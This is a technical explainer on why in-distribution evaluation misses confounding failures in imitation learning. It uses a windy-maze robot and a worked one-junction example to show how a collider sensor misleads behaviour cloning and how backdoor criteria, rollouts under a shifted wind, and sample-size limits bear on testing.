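# Why in-distribution evaluation misses confounding failures in imitation learning, and what to test instead

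## What are hidden confounders in imitation learning, and what does in-distribution evaluation measure?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from many recordings of a skilled demonstrator, called the expert. The recordings pair what the sensors registered at each moment with the action the expert took. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a policy, which is a rule that takes an observation and returns an action. The trained policy is called the imitator. Recordings normally contain no score for how well the task went. Engineers choose the method largely for that reason, because a numerical reward for something like good driving is hard to write down, while good drivers are easy to record. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, names robotics and autonomous driving as natural uses because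 people in those fields can demonstrate the behaviour they want but struggle to program it.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which uses the recordings to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the observation. Dean Pomerleau used it in 1988 to train a neural network to steer a vehicle. A cloned policy never acts during training. When it does act, small errors lead it into situations the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, so the errors compound.

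Other methods let the imitator practise in the environment, usually a simulator. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to tell the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the imitator when the two are hard to tell apart. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) gives every recorded expert step a reward of 1 and every imitator step a reward of 0, then trains the imitator on both with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) estimates the long-run value of each action, requiring the reward implied by those values to fit the expert's behaviour.

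In their standard form, all four methods assume that the imitator observes everything the expert observed. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) proves that if the imitator has every input to the expert's decision, and no hidden factor links the action to anything else, then a cloned policy that matches the expert's action probabilities also matches the expert's performance. Real recordings often break this assumption. For example, a driver may hear a horn that the camera does not pick up, or a person steering a robot by remote control may watch from across the room and see things the robot's cameras miss.

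### Hidden causes, and the difference between observing and setting

A confounder is a variable that influences two or more others and so makes them move together. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so an algorithm that learns from sales records that omit the season may conclude that higher prices drive higher sales. The season is a hidden confounder because it influenced the data but isn't recorded in them.

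Researchers reason about such cases with structural causal models. A model of this kind has four parts:

- the variables it explains, such as a robot's position, its action and the reading on its compass;
- background variables that come from outside, such as the wind;
- a function for each explained variable, which computes its value from its direct causes;
- a probability distribution over the background variables, written P(U).

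A causal diagram shows the same model as a drawing, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a double-headed arrow between any two variables that share a hidden cause. The functions and P(U) are separate parts of the model, so we can define the kind of change that matters most here precisely. In a *confounder shift*, P(U) changes and every function stays the same. For example, the wind blows from the west more often than it used to, but it still pushes a robot and deflects a needle according to the same physics.

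A causal model also supplies a notation for intervention. A compass needle pointing east is evidence about which way the robot faces and which way the wind is blowing, since both act on the needle, but it is evidence of neither if someone turned the needle east by hand. The notation do(W = east) represents turning the needle by hand. It replaces the function that normally determines W with the chosen value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Similarly, do(π) replaces the expert's rule for choosing actions with the policy π. If Y is the outcome of the task, then E[Y | do(π)] is the average outcome when the policy chooses the actions. This is the policy's *interventional value*, and it is what anyone who deploys an imitator cares about.

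A policy can copy an optimal expert's recorded behaviour perfectly and still have a poor interventional value. Zhang and colleagues show this with drone footage of a motorway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds and each driver's acceleration, but it cannot record the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers use. In their toy version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The right action is 1 when the tail light matches the recorded traffic variable and 0 when it does not, and a hidden fair coin decides whether they match. A driver who sees the light is right every time, so the expert's average reward is 1. In the footage, the driver's action looks like a coin flip whatever the traffic variable is. A clone reproduces that coin flip exactly and earns 0.5 on average.

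### The robot in the windy maze

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on confounded imitation, and one of its environments serves as a running example here. A simulated ant-like robot has to walk through a maze to a goal region within 1,000 steps. At each step, the policy receives 35 numbers and sets the torque on eight joints. The expert is a trained controller that receives the robot's position, joint angles, velocities and torso orientation. The imitator receives the same information, except that a compass reading, W, replaces the torso orientation.

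Wind blows through the maze in gusts that hold steady for a while and then change. It pushes the robot, makes the goal harder or easier to reach, and deflects the compass. In the causal graph, arrows therefore run into the compass from both the robot's orientation and the wind. No arrow runs out, because nothing that happens in the maze depends on the compass reading. Tagor and colleagues call a variable in this position a collider. The compass is also a *proxy signal*, an observed variable that has no effect on the task but carries information about hidden variables. The robot cannot sense which way it faces, so the compass is a useful clue to its orientation. How reliable that clue is depends on the wind.

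The orientation and the wind are both missing from the imitator's data, but in different ways. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden variables that the expert can see from those that nobody sees, and Shao's thesis builds on the same division. The first kind is privileged information. In the paper's airline example, pricing experts know about a seasonal pattern that the dataset omits. The second kind acts as noise. The experts do not know the fluctuating operating costs when they set a profit margin, but those costs still affect the final price.

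In the maze, the orientation is privileged information and the wind is hidden from everyone. Tagor and colleagues state that even the expert cannot sense the wind, which is one reason it sometimes fails to reach the goal. They also describe the wind as influencing the expert's turning. Since the expert cannot sense the wind, this influence must come from the wind's effect on the robot's body, presumably when a gust pushes the robot off its line and the expert steers back. In their diagram of a single moment, the wind affects the compass and the outcome, while the orientation affects the compass and the expert's action.

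An imitator should treat the two kinds of hidden confounder differently. The expert deliberately responded to privileged information, so the imitator gains by recovering it. Shao and colleagues propose a policy that uses the recent history of the episode to estimate what the expert knew, then does what the expert would do on average given that estimate. The expert did not deliberately respond to variables that nobody saw, so the imitator should not copy any pattern those variables left in the recordings.

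The maze fits this scheme only in part. In Shao and colleagues' model the unseen noise adds directly to the expert's action,

a = π_E(s, u_visible) + u_unseen,

where π_E is the expert's rule and s the observed state, and the unseen part does not touch the reward directly. The wind in the maze does affect the reward, and it corrupts a sensor reading where their noise corrupts the action. The question of who can see the variable carries over from one setting to the other. The equation does not, and neither do the guarantees that Shao and colleagues derive from it.

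Tagor and colleagues point out that both variables are hidden confounders from the imitator's side, because each influences several quantities that the imitator learns from or is judged on. In the maze, though, U stands for the wind, and P(U) for how often each wind occurs.

### Three ways to test an imitator

Suppose an engineer has trained an imitator for the maze and wants to know whether it works. The easiest check is the *held-out action error*. The engineer keeps some demonstrations out of training, feeds their recorded observations to the policy, and measures how far the predicted actions are from the expert's. For behaviour cloning, Tagor and colleagues set aside 20% of the data and stopped training when the error on that portion no longer improved. The check needs no simulator or robot. The policy's predictions don't affect the next observation, because every observation comes from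 the expert's own path through the maze.

A *closed-loop rollout* removes that protection. The engineer runs the policy in the maze, where each action determines what the policy observes next, and records how often it reaches the goal or how much reward it collects. If the gusts come from the same distribution as during the demonstrations, the result estimates E[Y | do(π)] under the training P(U). A rollout reveals compounding errors and the failure of the tail-light clone. On held-out footage, that clone predicts the wrong action half the time, which could mean either that the drivers were choosing between two equally good actions or that they were responding to something unrecorded. In a rollout, half the clone's actions earn no reward, which rules out the first explanation.

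The third test is a closed-loop rollout under a shifted P(U). Only the distribution of the wind changes, while the maze, the robot and the trained policy stay the same. The engineer now estimates E[Y | do(π)] for different weather. The shifted and unshifted rollouts both average the policy's performance over the possible winds, but they weight the winds differently. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) reports a similar test without wind. The experimenters built demonstrations in which irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the robot's goal, then removed the correlation at test time. A policy that had learned to infer the goal from those inputs failed.

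Held-out action error and the rollout under the training P(U) are both *in-distribution evaluation*. Held-out recordings come from the same source as the training recordings. The rollout is a harder and more independent test in one respect, because the policy meets situations created by its own actions. But the wind still deflects the needle as often, and in the same directions, as it did when the expert was recording, so a policy that steers by the compass is tested under the same conditions in which steering by the compass worked.

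Confounder shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift. Both are kinds of distribution shift, which *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) calls a recurring difficulty across imitation methods. Under *covariate shift*, some observations become more common and others rarer, but the right action for each observation stays the same. A robot that strays into a corridor the expert seldom used has this problem, and more demonstrations from that corridor would help. Confounder shift can change the right action for the same observation. When the robot is at a given spot and the needle points east, the best guess about its heading depends on which way the wind usually blows. If the prevailing wind changes, the same reading at the same spot can call for a different turn.

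A drop in score on the third test needs a baseline, since a stronger wind may simply make the maze harder for every algorithm. Tagor and colleagues therefore train each algorithm twice, once with every observed variable and once with only the variables that the causal diagram marks as safe to use. In the maze, this second version, the *causal variant*, receives everything but the compass. In their experiments, the two versions scored almost alike in rollouts under the training wind but very differently once the wind shifted. An engineer who has run only the first two tests has not compared the versions under a shifted wind, and often cannot do so before deployment. What can the engineer infer about the third test from a good score on the first two?

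## Why does training favour a misleading signal?

The maze is too complicated to calculate exactly which policy training selects. Tagor and colleagues also describe a much smaller problem, Confounded Route Choice, in which a robot makes one decision and every variable is 0 or 1. A reader can work out by hand which policy training selects in this problem and why.

### One junction, two routes

The robot stands at a junction, and its goal is equally likely to be on either side. Z is the goal's side and X is the robot's action, each coded as 0 or 1. If X equals Z, the robot takes an exposed route, which reaches the goal only in calm weather. If X differs from Z, it takes a sheltered route, which reaches the goal three times in four whatever the weather.

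During the demonstrations, the wind U blows (U = 1) a quarter of the time. Nobody, including the expert, can sense it. As far as the expert can know, each route succeeds three times in four, so it has no reason to prefer either and takes whichever one it happens to be facing. Its orientation O is 0 when it faces the exposed route and 1 when it faces the sheltered one, which it does two-thirds of the time. The expert's rule is X = Z ⊕ O, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 0 when its inputs match and 1 when they differ.

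The imitator observes the goal side but not the orientation, O. Instead, it observes a compass reading, W = O ⊕ U, which is correct in calm weather and reversed in wind.

Orientation and wind can combine in four ways. The table shows how often each combination occurs in twelve perfectly representative demonstrations, first in the weather during the recordings and then in weather where the wind blows three-quarters of the time.

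| Robot faces, and expert takes | Weather | Compass reads | Out of 12, wind 1/4 of the time | Out of 12, wind 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exposed route (O = 0) | calm | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| exposed route (O = 0) | windy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| sheltered route (O = 1) | calm | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| sheltered route (O = 1) | windy | 0 | 2 | 6 |

### The best predictor follows the compass

Behaviour cloning needs the probability of each expert action given what the imitator observes. Under the training wind, the compass reads 0 in five of the twelve demonstrations, and the expert took the exposed route in three of them. It reads 1 in the other seven, and the expert took the sheltered route in six. Bayes' rule gives the same answers from the underlying probabilities:

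P(exposed | W = 0) = (1/3 × 3/4) / (1/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/5

P(sheltered | W = 1) = (2/3 × 3/4) / (2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4) = 6/7

Neither fraction depends on the goal side, because the orientation and the wind are independent of it. A learner that minimises wrong predictions picks the more likely action for each observation. Both fractions exceed one half, so the learner takes the exposed route when the compass reads 0 and the sheltered route when it reads 1. It therefore follows the compass: X = Z ⊕ W.

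The accuracy figures from here on follow from the paper's probabilities but do not appear in it. The compass follower predicts the expert's action correctly whenever the weather is calm, which is nine times in twelve, or 75%. Without the compass, the best prediction is that the expert always takes the sheltered route, which is right eight times in twelve, or 67%. An engineer who compares the two policies on held-out demonstrations will find the compass follower about eight percentage points more accurate. The advantage is real in the sense that it would appear again in new demonstrations from the same weather.

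Training also favours the compass when the score is based on probabilities instead of error counts. Many cloned policies output probabilities, and engineers train them to give high probability to the action the expert took. The compass helps with this because it cuts the average uncertainty about the expert's route from 0.92 bits to 0.75 bits.

If the wind instead blows with probability s and the expert keeps to the same rule, the compass follower is right only in calm weather, so its accuracy is 1 − s. At s = 3/4 that is 25%, worse than a coin toss. The policy that ignores the compass still scores 67%, because the wind doesn't affect which way the expert faces. The two policies are equally accurate at s = 1/3, so following the compass helped during training only because the wind blew less than a third of the time in the recordings.

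The last column of the table shows the changed conditional probabilities. When the compass reads 0, the expert now takes the exposed route in one demonstration out of seven. When it reads 1, the expert takes the sheltered route in two out of five. For both readings, the likelier action has switched. The frequency of the readings has also changed, with W = 1 falling from 7/12 to 5/12, but Tagor and colleagues point out that allowing for this would not fix the policy, because its fault is in the action it attaches to each reading.

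The imitator faces no other difficulty. It makes only one decision, so errors cannot compound. The data have no gaps, since every combination of goal side, compass reading and action accounts for at least 1/24 of the demonstrations.

### How the compass links the expert's choice to the wind

The compass predicts the expert's action because the orientation determines the action and also moves the needle. But the wind also moves the needle and determines whether the exposed route succeeds. The compass is therefore a collider, a common effect of the orientation and the wind, and a policy that conditions on it picks up an association between them that neither cause produced.

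Across the table's twelve demonstrations under the training wind, the expert's route is unrelated to the weather. The wind blew in one of the four exposed runs and two of the eight sheltered runs, a quarter of each. But when the compass read 0, all three exposed runs were calm and both sheltered runs were windy. When it read 1, all six sheltered runs were calm and the single exposed run was windy. Once the reading is fixed, the expert's route predicts the weather exactly, even though the expert could not sense the wind and the wind did not steer the expert.

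If the needle reads 0 and the expert went the sheltered way, then the expert was facing that way and a correct needle would have read 1. Only wind deflects the needle, so wind must have caused the error. More generally, when two independent causes share an effect and that effect is known, learning about one cause also gives information about the other.

The imitator therefore copies the expert's choices without matching the circumstances in which the expert made them. In the recordings, every exposed run at a reading of 0 took place in calm weather. An imitator that takes the exposed route at every reading of 0 will also take it in windy weather, which accounts for two of every five such readings. This lowers its success rate slightly under the training wind and a great deal when the wind picks up.

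The junction leaves out the wind's push on the robot, so the collider alone produces the whole effect.

### A test for which inputs are safe

Building a causal variant requires deciding which observed variables the policy may use. For single decisions, Zhang and colleagues provide a rule called the π-backdoor criterion. It requires a set of observed variables such that, once their values are fixed, nothing connects the action to the outcome except the action's own effect. Researchers call the chosen variables an *adjustment set*, which is admissible if it meets the criterion.

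Checking the rule means tracing paths through the causal diagram, in either direction along the arrows. Two facts are enough to decide whether a path carries an association:

- A path that runs through an ordinary variable is open until the policy conditions on that variable.
- A path that runs into a collider, where two arrowheads meet, is closed until the policy conditions on the collider or on something the collider affects.

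Formally, let G be the causal diagram, X the action and Y the outcome. Delete every arrow that leaves X, so that only connections other than the action's own effect remain, and call the result G⁻. A set C is admissible if the policy can observe everything in it before acting and

(Y ⫫ X | C) in G⁻,

which means that, given C, no open path joins X to Y in G⁻.

The junction's diagram has seven arrows: Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y, O → X, O → W, U → W and U → Y. Deleting X → Y leaves two paths between the action and the outcome:

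X ← Z → Y

X ← O → W ← U → Y

The path through the goal side, Z, is open, so the policy must condition on Z to close it. The path through the compass, W, is closed because two arrowheads meet at W, but conditioning on W would open it. An imitator that sees Z and W has four possible sets of inputs. The empty set leaves the path through Z open, {W} leaves both paths open, and {Z, W} opens the path through W. Only {Z} is admissible, so the policy must not use the compass.

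Zhang and colleagues prove that if an admissible set exists, a policy that reproduces the expert's action probabilities given that set achieves the same distribution of outcomes as the expert in every causal model that fits the diagram. Without such a set, no policy is guaranteed to do so. The motorway problem has no admissible set, because the imitator never observes the tail light and so cannot close the path through it. Because the guarantee has to cover every model with the same diagram, a policy can still work in a particular model when no admissible set exists. Zhang and colleagues also show that the probabilities in the recordings sometimes identify such a policy when the diagram alone does not.

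At the junction, the policy with the guarantee takes the sheltered route at random two times in three. The expert took it equally often, and its choices were also random with respect to the wind, because the expert's orientation had no connection with the weather. Yet the policy scores poorly on held-out data. It matches the expert's individual choices only 5/9 of the time (56%), because two independent random choices often differ. Selecting by held-out accuracy would rank it below the policy that always takes the sheltered route, and well below the compass follower.

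Zhang and colleagues tested a diagram of the same shape on an altered version of the motorway problem, in which the drone also records whether the car on the left is braking. That car's driver reacts to the hidden tail light and to the weather, which also affects the reward. The left-hand car's braking is therefore a collider, like the compass, and only the front car's velocity is a safe input. The researchers trained one imitator on the velocity alone and another on both variables, then measured how far each one's distribution of rewards was from the expert's. The distance was 0.0018 with velocity alone and 0.2937 with both variables. The weather had the same distribution for the expert and both imitators, so in this model using the collider made the imitation much worse without any shift.

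### From one decision to a thousand

When a robot in a maze takes many actions, checking each one separately is not enough. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) give a small counterexample in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. Two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, each come up 0 or 1. The expert's first action, X₁, copies U₁. The expert and the imitator then both see a signal equal to U₁ ⊕ U₂, and the expert's second action, X₂, copies it. The task succeeds when X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂ = 0, which is always true for the expert. The imitator can copy the second action perfectly, but it has to guess the first because it cannot see U₁, so it succeeds half the time. This problem still passes an older version of the backdoor test for sequences of actions.

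The older test goes wrong because it leaves out how the imitator will choose its later actions. Kumor and colleagues put those choices into the diagram. Their *sequential π-backdoor criterion* starts from the last action and works backwards. To check action Xᵢ, it uses an altered diagram Gᵢ′, built in two steps:

1. Delete every arrow into each later action, which removes the expert's reasons for taking it.
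2. Draw an arrow into each later action Xⱼ from every variable in its own adjustment set Cⱼ, which puts the imitator's reasons in their place.

The sets C₁, C₂ and so on satisfy the criterion if, for every action Xᵢ, at least one of two conditions holds:

- (Xᵢ ⫫ Y | Cᵢ) in Gᵢ′ after deleting the arrows that leave Xᵢ; or
- no chain of arrows leads from Xᵢ to Y in Gᵢ′.

The independence condition applies the single-decision test to the altered diagram. The condition about chains of arrows covers mistakes that do not matter because a later action makes up for them. In the coin example, the first action fails both conditions. It still affects the outcome, and the altered diagram contains an open path from X₁ back to U₁, then forward through the signal and the imitator's second action to the outcome. The imitator cannot close that path when it takes its first action, because the signal has not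 yet appeared. Kumor and colleagues prove that this criterion, like its single-decision version, is both necessary and sufficient.

In the maze, every time step has its own compass reading, and conditioning on any of them opens the path

Xₜ ← Oₜ → Wₜ ← Uₜ → Y,

so the compass drops out at every step. Running the full calculation is slow. It took Tagor and colleagues more than four hours for an episode of 2,000 steps. They therefore solve the problem for a short stretch of time and reuse the answer throughout the episode. They prove that this shortcut gives valid sets as long as hidden influences reach back no further than a fixed number of steps and the causal structure stays the same over time. For the ant robot, they set the window at ten steps.

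At the junction, the guarantee holds in full because the hidden orientation affects only the expert's action and the compass. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge, however, that hiding the orientation breaks the full condition in the maze, presumably because the way a robot faces also affects where it goes next. Leaving out the compass still removes the path through the wind, but the resulting policy only approximates the expert, and experiments have to test whether the approximation is good enough.

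A forbidden input does not always do much harm, either. Kumor and colleagues sampled 10,000 random causal models for each of several diagrams and measured the average gap between the expert's performance and a clone's. For a diagram containing a variable that the clone should ignore, the gap was 0.13% when the clone used everything and 0.04%, about the level of sampling noise, when it used only the admissible set. In the junction and altered motorway examples, the particular probabilities make the harm greater.

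The same simulations are also evidence against dropping every suspicious variable. In another diagram, the expert did not use one variable directly, but the clone needed it to close a path. Clones restricted to the expert's inputs showed a gap of 0.20%, compared with 0.05% for clones that used all the variables. Whether it is a mistake to drop a variable or to keep it depends on the diagram.

### The diagram has to come from outside the data

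The criterion requires a causal diagram, which cannot be determined from the recordings alone. Suppose a different expert at the junction cannot sense its own orientation and reads the compass instead. It takes the exposed route three times in five when the needle reads 0, and the sheltered route six times in seven when the needle reads 1. Recordings of the goal side, the compass and the action would be statistically identical to those of the original expert, but the diagram would now have an arrow to the action from the compass and none from the orientation. The wind therefore affects the action through the needle, as well as affecting the outcome. An imitator of this expert must condition on the compass to close that path, so {Z, W} is the only admissible set, whereas an imitator of the original expert must ignore the compass.

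Someone therefore has to know which sensors the expert used and what disturbs each of the imitator's sensors. Kumor and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, but regard it as unavoidable for any agent acting in an environment with hidden variables. The requirement is easy to meet in a simulated maze, because the experimenters built the wind and the compass themselves. It is hard to meet for a car with dozens of sensors and a human driver, and an error in the diagram could make the method discard a signal that the policy needs.

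### Would more data, a larger network or a longer history help?

An engineer still needs the diagram at the junction because a larger network would not help. The imitator can make only four different observations (two goal sides times two compass readings), so a table with four entries can represent every deterministic policy. Of these policies, the compass follower already predicts the expert best.

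More data from the same weather makes the problem slightly worse. With five demonstrations at a reading of 0, most take the exposed route in 68% of samples, and the learner misses the pattern in the rest. With 25 such demonstrations, it finds the pattern 85% of the time. As the sample grows, the estimates settle on 3/5 and 6/7, and the learner follows the compass more reliably.

Adding data from different weather can remove the misleading signal. If half the demonstrations came from the original weather and half from weather with wind three-quarters of the time, the compass needle would be wrong as often as right. It would then carry no information about the expert's route, so a learner would gain nothing from using it. This remedy works by changing P(U) in the recordings, and an engineer has to know that the wind matters before they can collect the right data.

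Giving some demonstrations more weight than others does not help either, as Tagor and colleagues prove for the junction. The compass follower makes the best prediction at each of the four observations separately, so it has the lowest total error however a method weights them. The proof shows that several algorithms designed to withstand changes in how often observations occur also return the compass follower, including those that optimise for the worst case over a range of such changes.

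A longer history changes the conditional that the learner fits. In the maze, the policy could base its action on many past readings, which might contain clues about the current wind because gusts hold steady for a while. But Tagor and colleagues observe that a network reading the raw history still receives the compass reading at every step, and that its training objective doesn't discourage using it. Compass readings improve the network's predictions under the training wind, so it learns to use them in whatever way worked under that wind.

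Tagor and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from 2022, in which Gokul Swamy and colleagues proved that sequence models can eventually recover an expert's behaviour even when the expert had information the models lack, provided the models learn from their own attempts in the environment. The same work found that methods which learn from other policies' data tend to rely on confounded features. The positive result applies to information that the expert had and used, such as the orientation, and not to a sensor whose error rate changes after training.

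## Why does a good in-distribution score not settle performance after a shift?

The compass follower predicts the expert's route better than any other policy at the junction, but whoever deploys the robot wants to know how often it reaches the goal. That success rate is the policy's interventional value, and the junction is small enough that we can calculate it exactly.

In calm weather the compass is correct, so the compass follower takes the exposed route one time in three and always succeeds there. It takes the sheltered route the rest of the time and succeeds on three-quarters of those runs, so its success rate in calm weather is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6. In wind the needle points the wrong way, so the compass follower takes the exposed route two times in three and fails every time. It still succeeds on three-quarters of its sheltered runs, so its success rate in wind is 1/3 × 3/4 =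 1/4. The wind blew a quarter of the time during the demonstrations, so the overall success rate is 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 11/16, or 0.688.

Tagor and colleagues calculate the same quantity for the expert and for four imitators, two that use the compass and two that don't. In each pair, one imitator always takes the route the expert is more likely to take, and the other chooses at random in the expert's recorded proportions.

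| Policy | Always calm | Always windy | Training wind (1/4 of the time) | Deployment wind (3/4 of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Compass-free copy (sheltered route at random, two times in three) | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Sheltered policy (always the sheltered route) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Compass follower | 0.833 | 0.250 | 0.688 | 0.396 |
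| Stochastic compass user (random, in proportions that depend on the reading) | 0.824 | 0.414 | 0.721 | 0.517 |

In the training wind, all five policies score between 68.8% and 75%. When the wind blows three-quarters of the time, the compass follower succeeds on only about 40% of its runs, while the sheltered policy still succeeds on 75%. The expert also gets worse, because it takes the exposed route a third of the time and the wind now usually blocks that route, so even a perfect copy of the expert would lose 17 percentage points.

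### One point on a line

Let s be the probability of wind, V₀ a policy's success rate when the weather is always calm, and V₁ its success rate when the weather is always windy. Then

V(s) = E[Y | do(π)] = (1 − s) V₀ + s V₁.

This is the ordinary rule for averaging over two cases. A confounder shift changes s but not V₀ or V₁, so a policy's value plotted against s is a straight line from V₀ to V₁. The line drops by 7/12 for the compass follower and by 1/3 for the expert, and it is flat for the sheltered policy.

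A rollout in the training wind estimates the height of that line at s = 1/4 and gives no information about its slope. Suppose an engineer measures 0.721 and has not logged which runs were windy. The measurement means that 3/4 V₀ + 1/4 V₁ = 0.721. Solving for V₀ and substituting the result into the formula for s = 3/4 gives

V(3/4) = 1/3 × 0.721 + 2/3 × V₁.

V₁ is a success rate, so it lies between 0 and 1, and both extremes fit the measurement. If V₁ is 0, then V₀ is 0.962; if V₁ is 1, then V₀ is 0.629. The success rate at deployment could therefore be anything from 0.24 to 0.91. For the stochastic compass user it is 0.517, but a policy at either end of the range would have produced the same training score. (An engineer who had logged the wind could score the calm and windy runs separately and would know both ends of the line.)

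These limits apply when the policy is treated as a black box. Someone who knows how often each route succeeds, how the needle behaves and which inputs the policy receives can narrow the range to between 0.32 and 0.59. All of that narrowing comes from knowledge of the junction, and people seldom know the physics of the hidden variable that well in a real deployment. If they did, they could calculate the answer without a test.

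A good training score also doesn't settle how a policy that ignores the compass will perform after a shift. A robot that always took the exposed route would succeed whenever the weather was calm, so it would score 0.750 in the training wind, the same as the expert and the sheltered policy. At deployment it would score 0.250. A line can slope steeply because a sensor misleads the policy, or because the policy takes a route that depends on good weather.

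The same algebra shows what a good score does establish. For any two wind probabilities s and t,

V(t) − V(s) = (t − s)(V₁ − V₀),

so the success rate cannot change by more than the wind probability does. If the wind rises from 25% to 30%, a policy that scored 0.721 must still score between 0.67 and 0.74. An in-distribution score therefore supports conclusions about nearby weather, provided that someone can put a limit on how far the weather will move.

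In the maze, the robot meets a sequence of gusts, and its success rate is an average over all possible sequences, weighted by their probabilities. The equivalent rule is that if a shift moves a fraction δ of the total probability from some sequences to others, the success rate changes by at most δ. But small changes in the probabilities of each gust can add up over an episode. Suppose an episode contained 20 independent gusts, and the chance that each one came from the west rose from 25% to 30%. The shift would then move about 20% of the probability between sequences, so the policy's success rate could fall by up to about 20 percentage points.

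### What more episodes can and cannot fix

With 100 test episodes, a score of 0.721 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09, and the possible deployment values run from 0.21 to 0.94. With 10,000 episodes, the interval shrinks to ±0.009, but the possible deployment values still run from 0.24 to 0.91. A million episodes would leave that range the same to two decimal places. Statisticians call this remaining uncertainty an identification problem, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would not resolve it. Sampling error, which shrinks as episodes accumulate, is a separate, statistical problem.

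The statistical problem is also serious. Both compass users already do slightly worse than the sheltered policy in the training wind, so a large enough test would show a difference. A standard formula gives the number of episodes that each policy needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the policies are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. For the compass follower and the sheltered policy in the training wind, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.215 + 0.188) / 0.0625², or about 810 episodes per policy.

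| Policies compared | Episodes each, training wind | Episodes each, deployment wind |
|---|---|---|
| Compass follower and sheltered policy | 810 | 27 |
| Stochastic compass user and sheltered policy | 3,700 | 63 |
| Stochastic compass user and compass-free copy | 3,700 | 870 |

Most of the variation comes from the squared difference in the denominator. The compass follower trails the sheltered policy by 6 points in the training wind and by 35 points at deployment, and this larger gap cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of 30. In the last row, however, the compass-free copy also performs worse when the wind picks up, so the gap between the two random policies stays narrow, and a short test under a shifted wind could still miss it.

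Few laboratories run hundreds of trials on a physical robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), which compares four imitation policies on a low-cost arm, reports success rates out of 40 rollouts. An engineer who ran each policy for 40 episodes in the training wind would detect the compass follower's disadvantage about one time in ten. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes a sequential test in which the number of trials depends on how hard the comparison is. Such a test could stop early at deployment, where the sheltered policy is far ahead, but it would have to keep running in the training wind, where the true success rates are close.

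In-distribution evaluation can sometimes detect the effect of confounding in this example. At the junction, confounding already leaves the compass follower with a 6-point deficit under the training wind. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the number Tagor and colleagues ran for three of their four maze tasks, an engineer would have an 88% chance of detecting that deficit, though only about a 30% chance with the stochastic compass user. Their claim about the maze experiments, that "confounding cannot be revealed by in-distribution evaluation", therefore needs some care. Their description of the bias in the example as "nearly invisible" during training is more accurate. Even after detecting a deficit, the engineer would not know whether a hidden variable caused it or how much larger it would become in different weather.

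### Choosing a checkpoint by held-out error

During training, engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals and later choose one to deploy. A common rule is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out action error. Tagor and colleagues' early stopping for behaviour cloning is a version of this rule.

At the junction, choosing the policy with the highest held-out accuracy selects the compass follower, which has the lowest success rate of the four imitators in both kinds of weather. If a network learned to take the sheltered route early in training and to follow the compass later, the later checkpoint would have the lower held-out error. The engineer would therefore keep it, and the success rate at deployment would fall from 0.750 to 0.396.

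Held-out error is an unreliable guide on ordinary robot tasks as well. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* finds that every model's held-out error fell and its success rate rose as the number of demonstrations grew from 12 to 200. But the error depended almost entirely on the amount of training data, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.99 against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the link between error and success disappeared. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a case study of a chess-playing robot, reports that with 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the robot never succeeded. The loss then more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%. Neither result demonstrates confounding, since compounding errors could also weaken the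 link, but both give engineers reason to distrust held-out error even when no hidden variable is involved.

Choosing a policy by its success rate in closed-loop rollouts avoids the contradiction between prediction and performance, but it still optimises for the training weather. For example, a policy could reverse the compass follower, taking the sheltered route when the needle reads 0 and the exposed route when it reads 1. This makes sense in the training wind, where the weather is calm only three times in five when the needle reads 0, too risky for the exposed route, but six times in seven when it reads 1. The reversed policy succeeds on 81% of its runs in the training wind, more than the expert or any policy in the table. At deployment it succeeds on 60%, well below the sheltered policy's 75%. Behaviour cloning would not produce the reversed policy, because it contradicts the expert most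 of the time, but a method that learned from reward in the training wind could. An engineer who knew every policy's exact training success rate would still choose the wrong policy for the windier weather at deployment.

### Reweighting the data

Engineers already have methods for distribution shift. They can give more weight to the demonstrations that resemble deployment, or train the policy to cope with the worst case over a range of possible conditions.

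Suppose the engineer learns how often the compass will show each reading at deployment and reweights the held-out demonstrations to match. On the reweighted data, the estimated error is 29% for the compass follower and 41% for the sheltered policy. In the deployment weather, the compass follower disagrees with the expert 75% of the time and the sheltered policy 33% of the time. The reweighting matches the frequency of each reading exactly, but it ranks the policies in the wrong order because it keeps the old relation between each reading and the expert's action.

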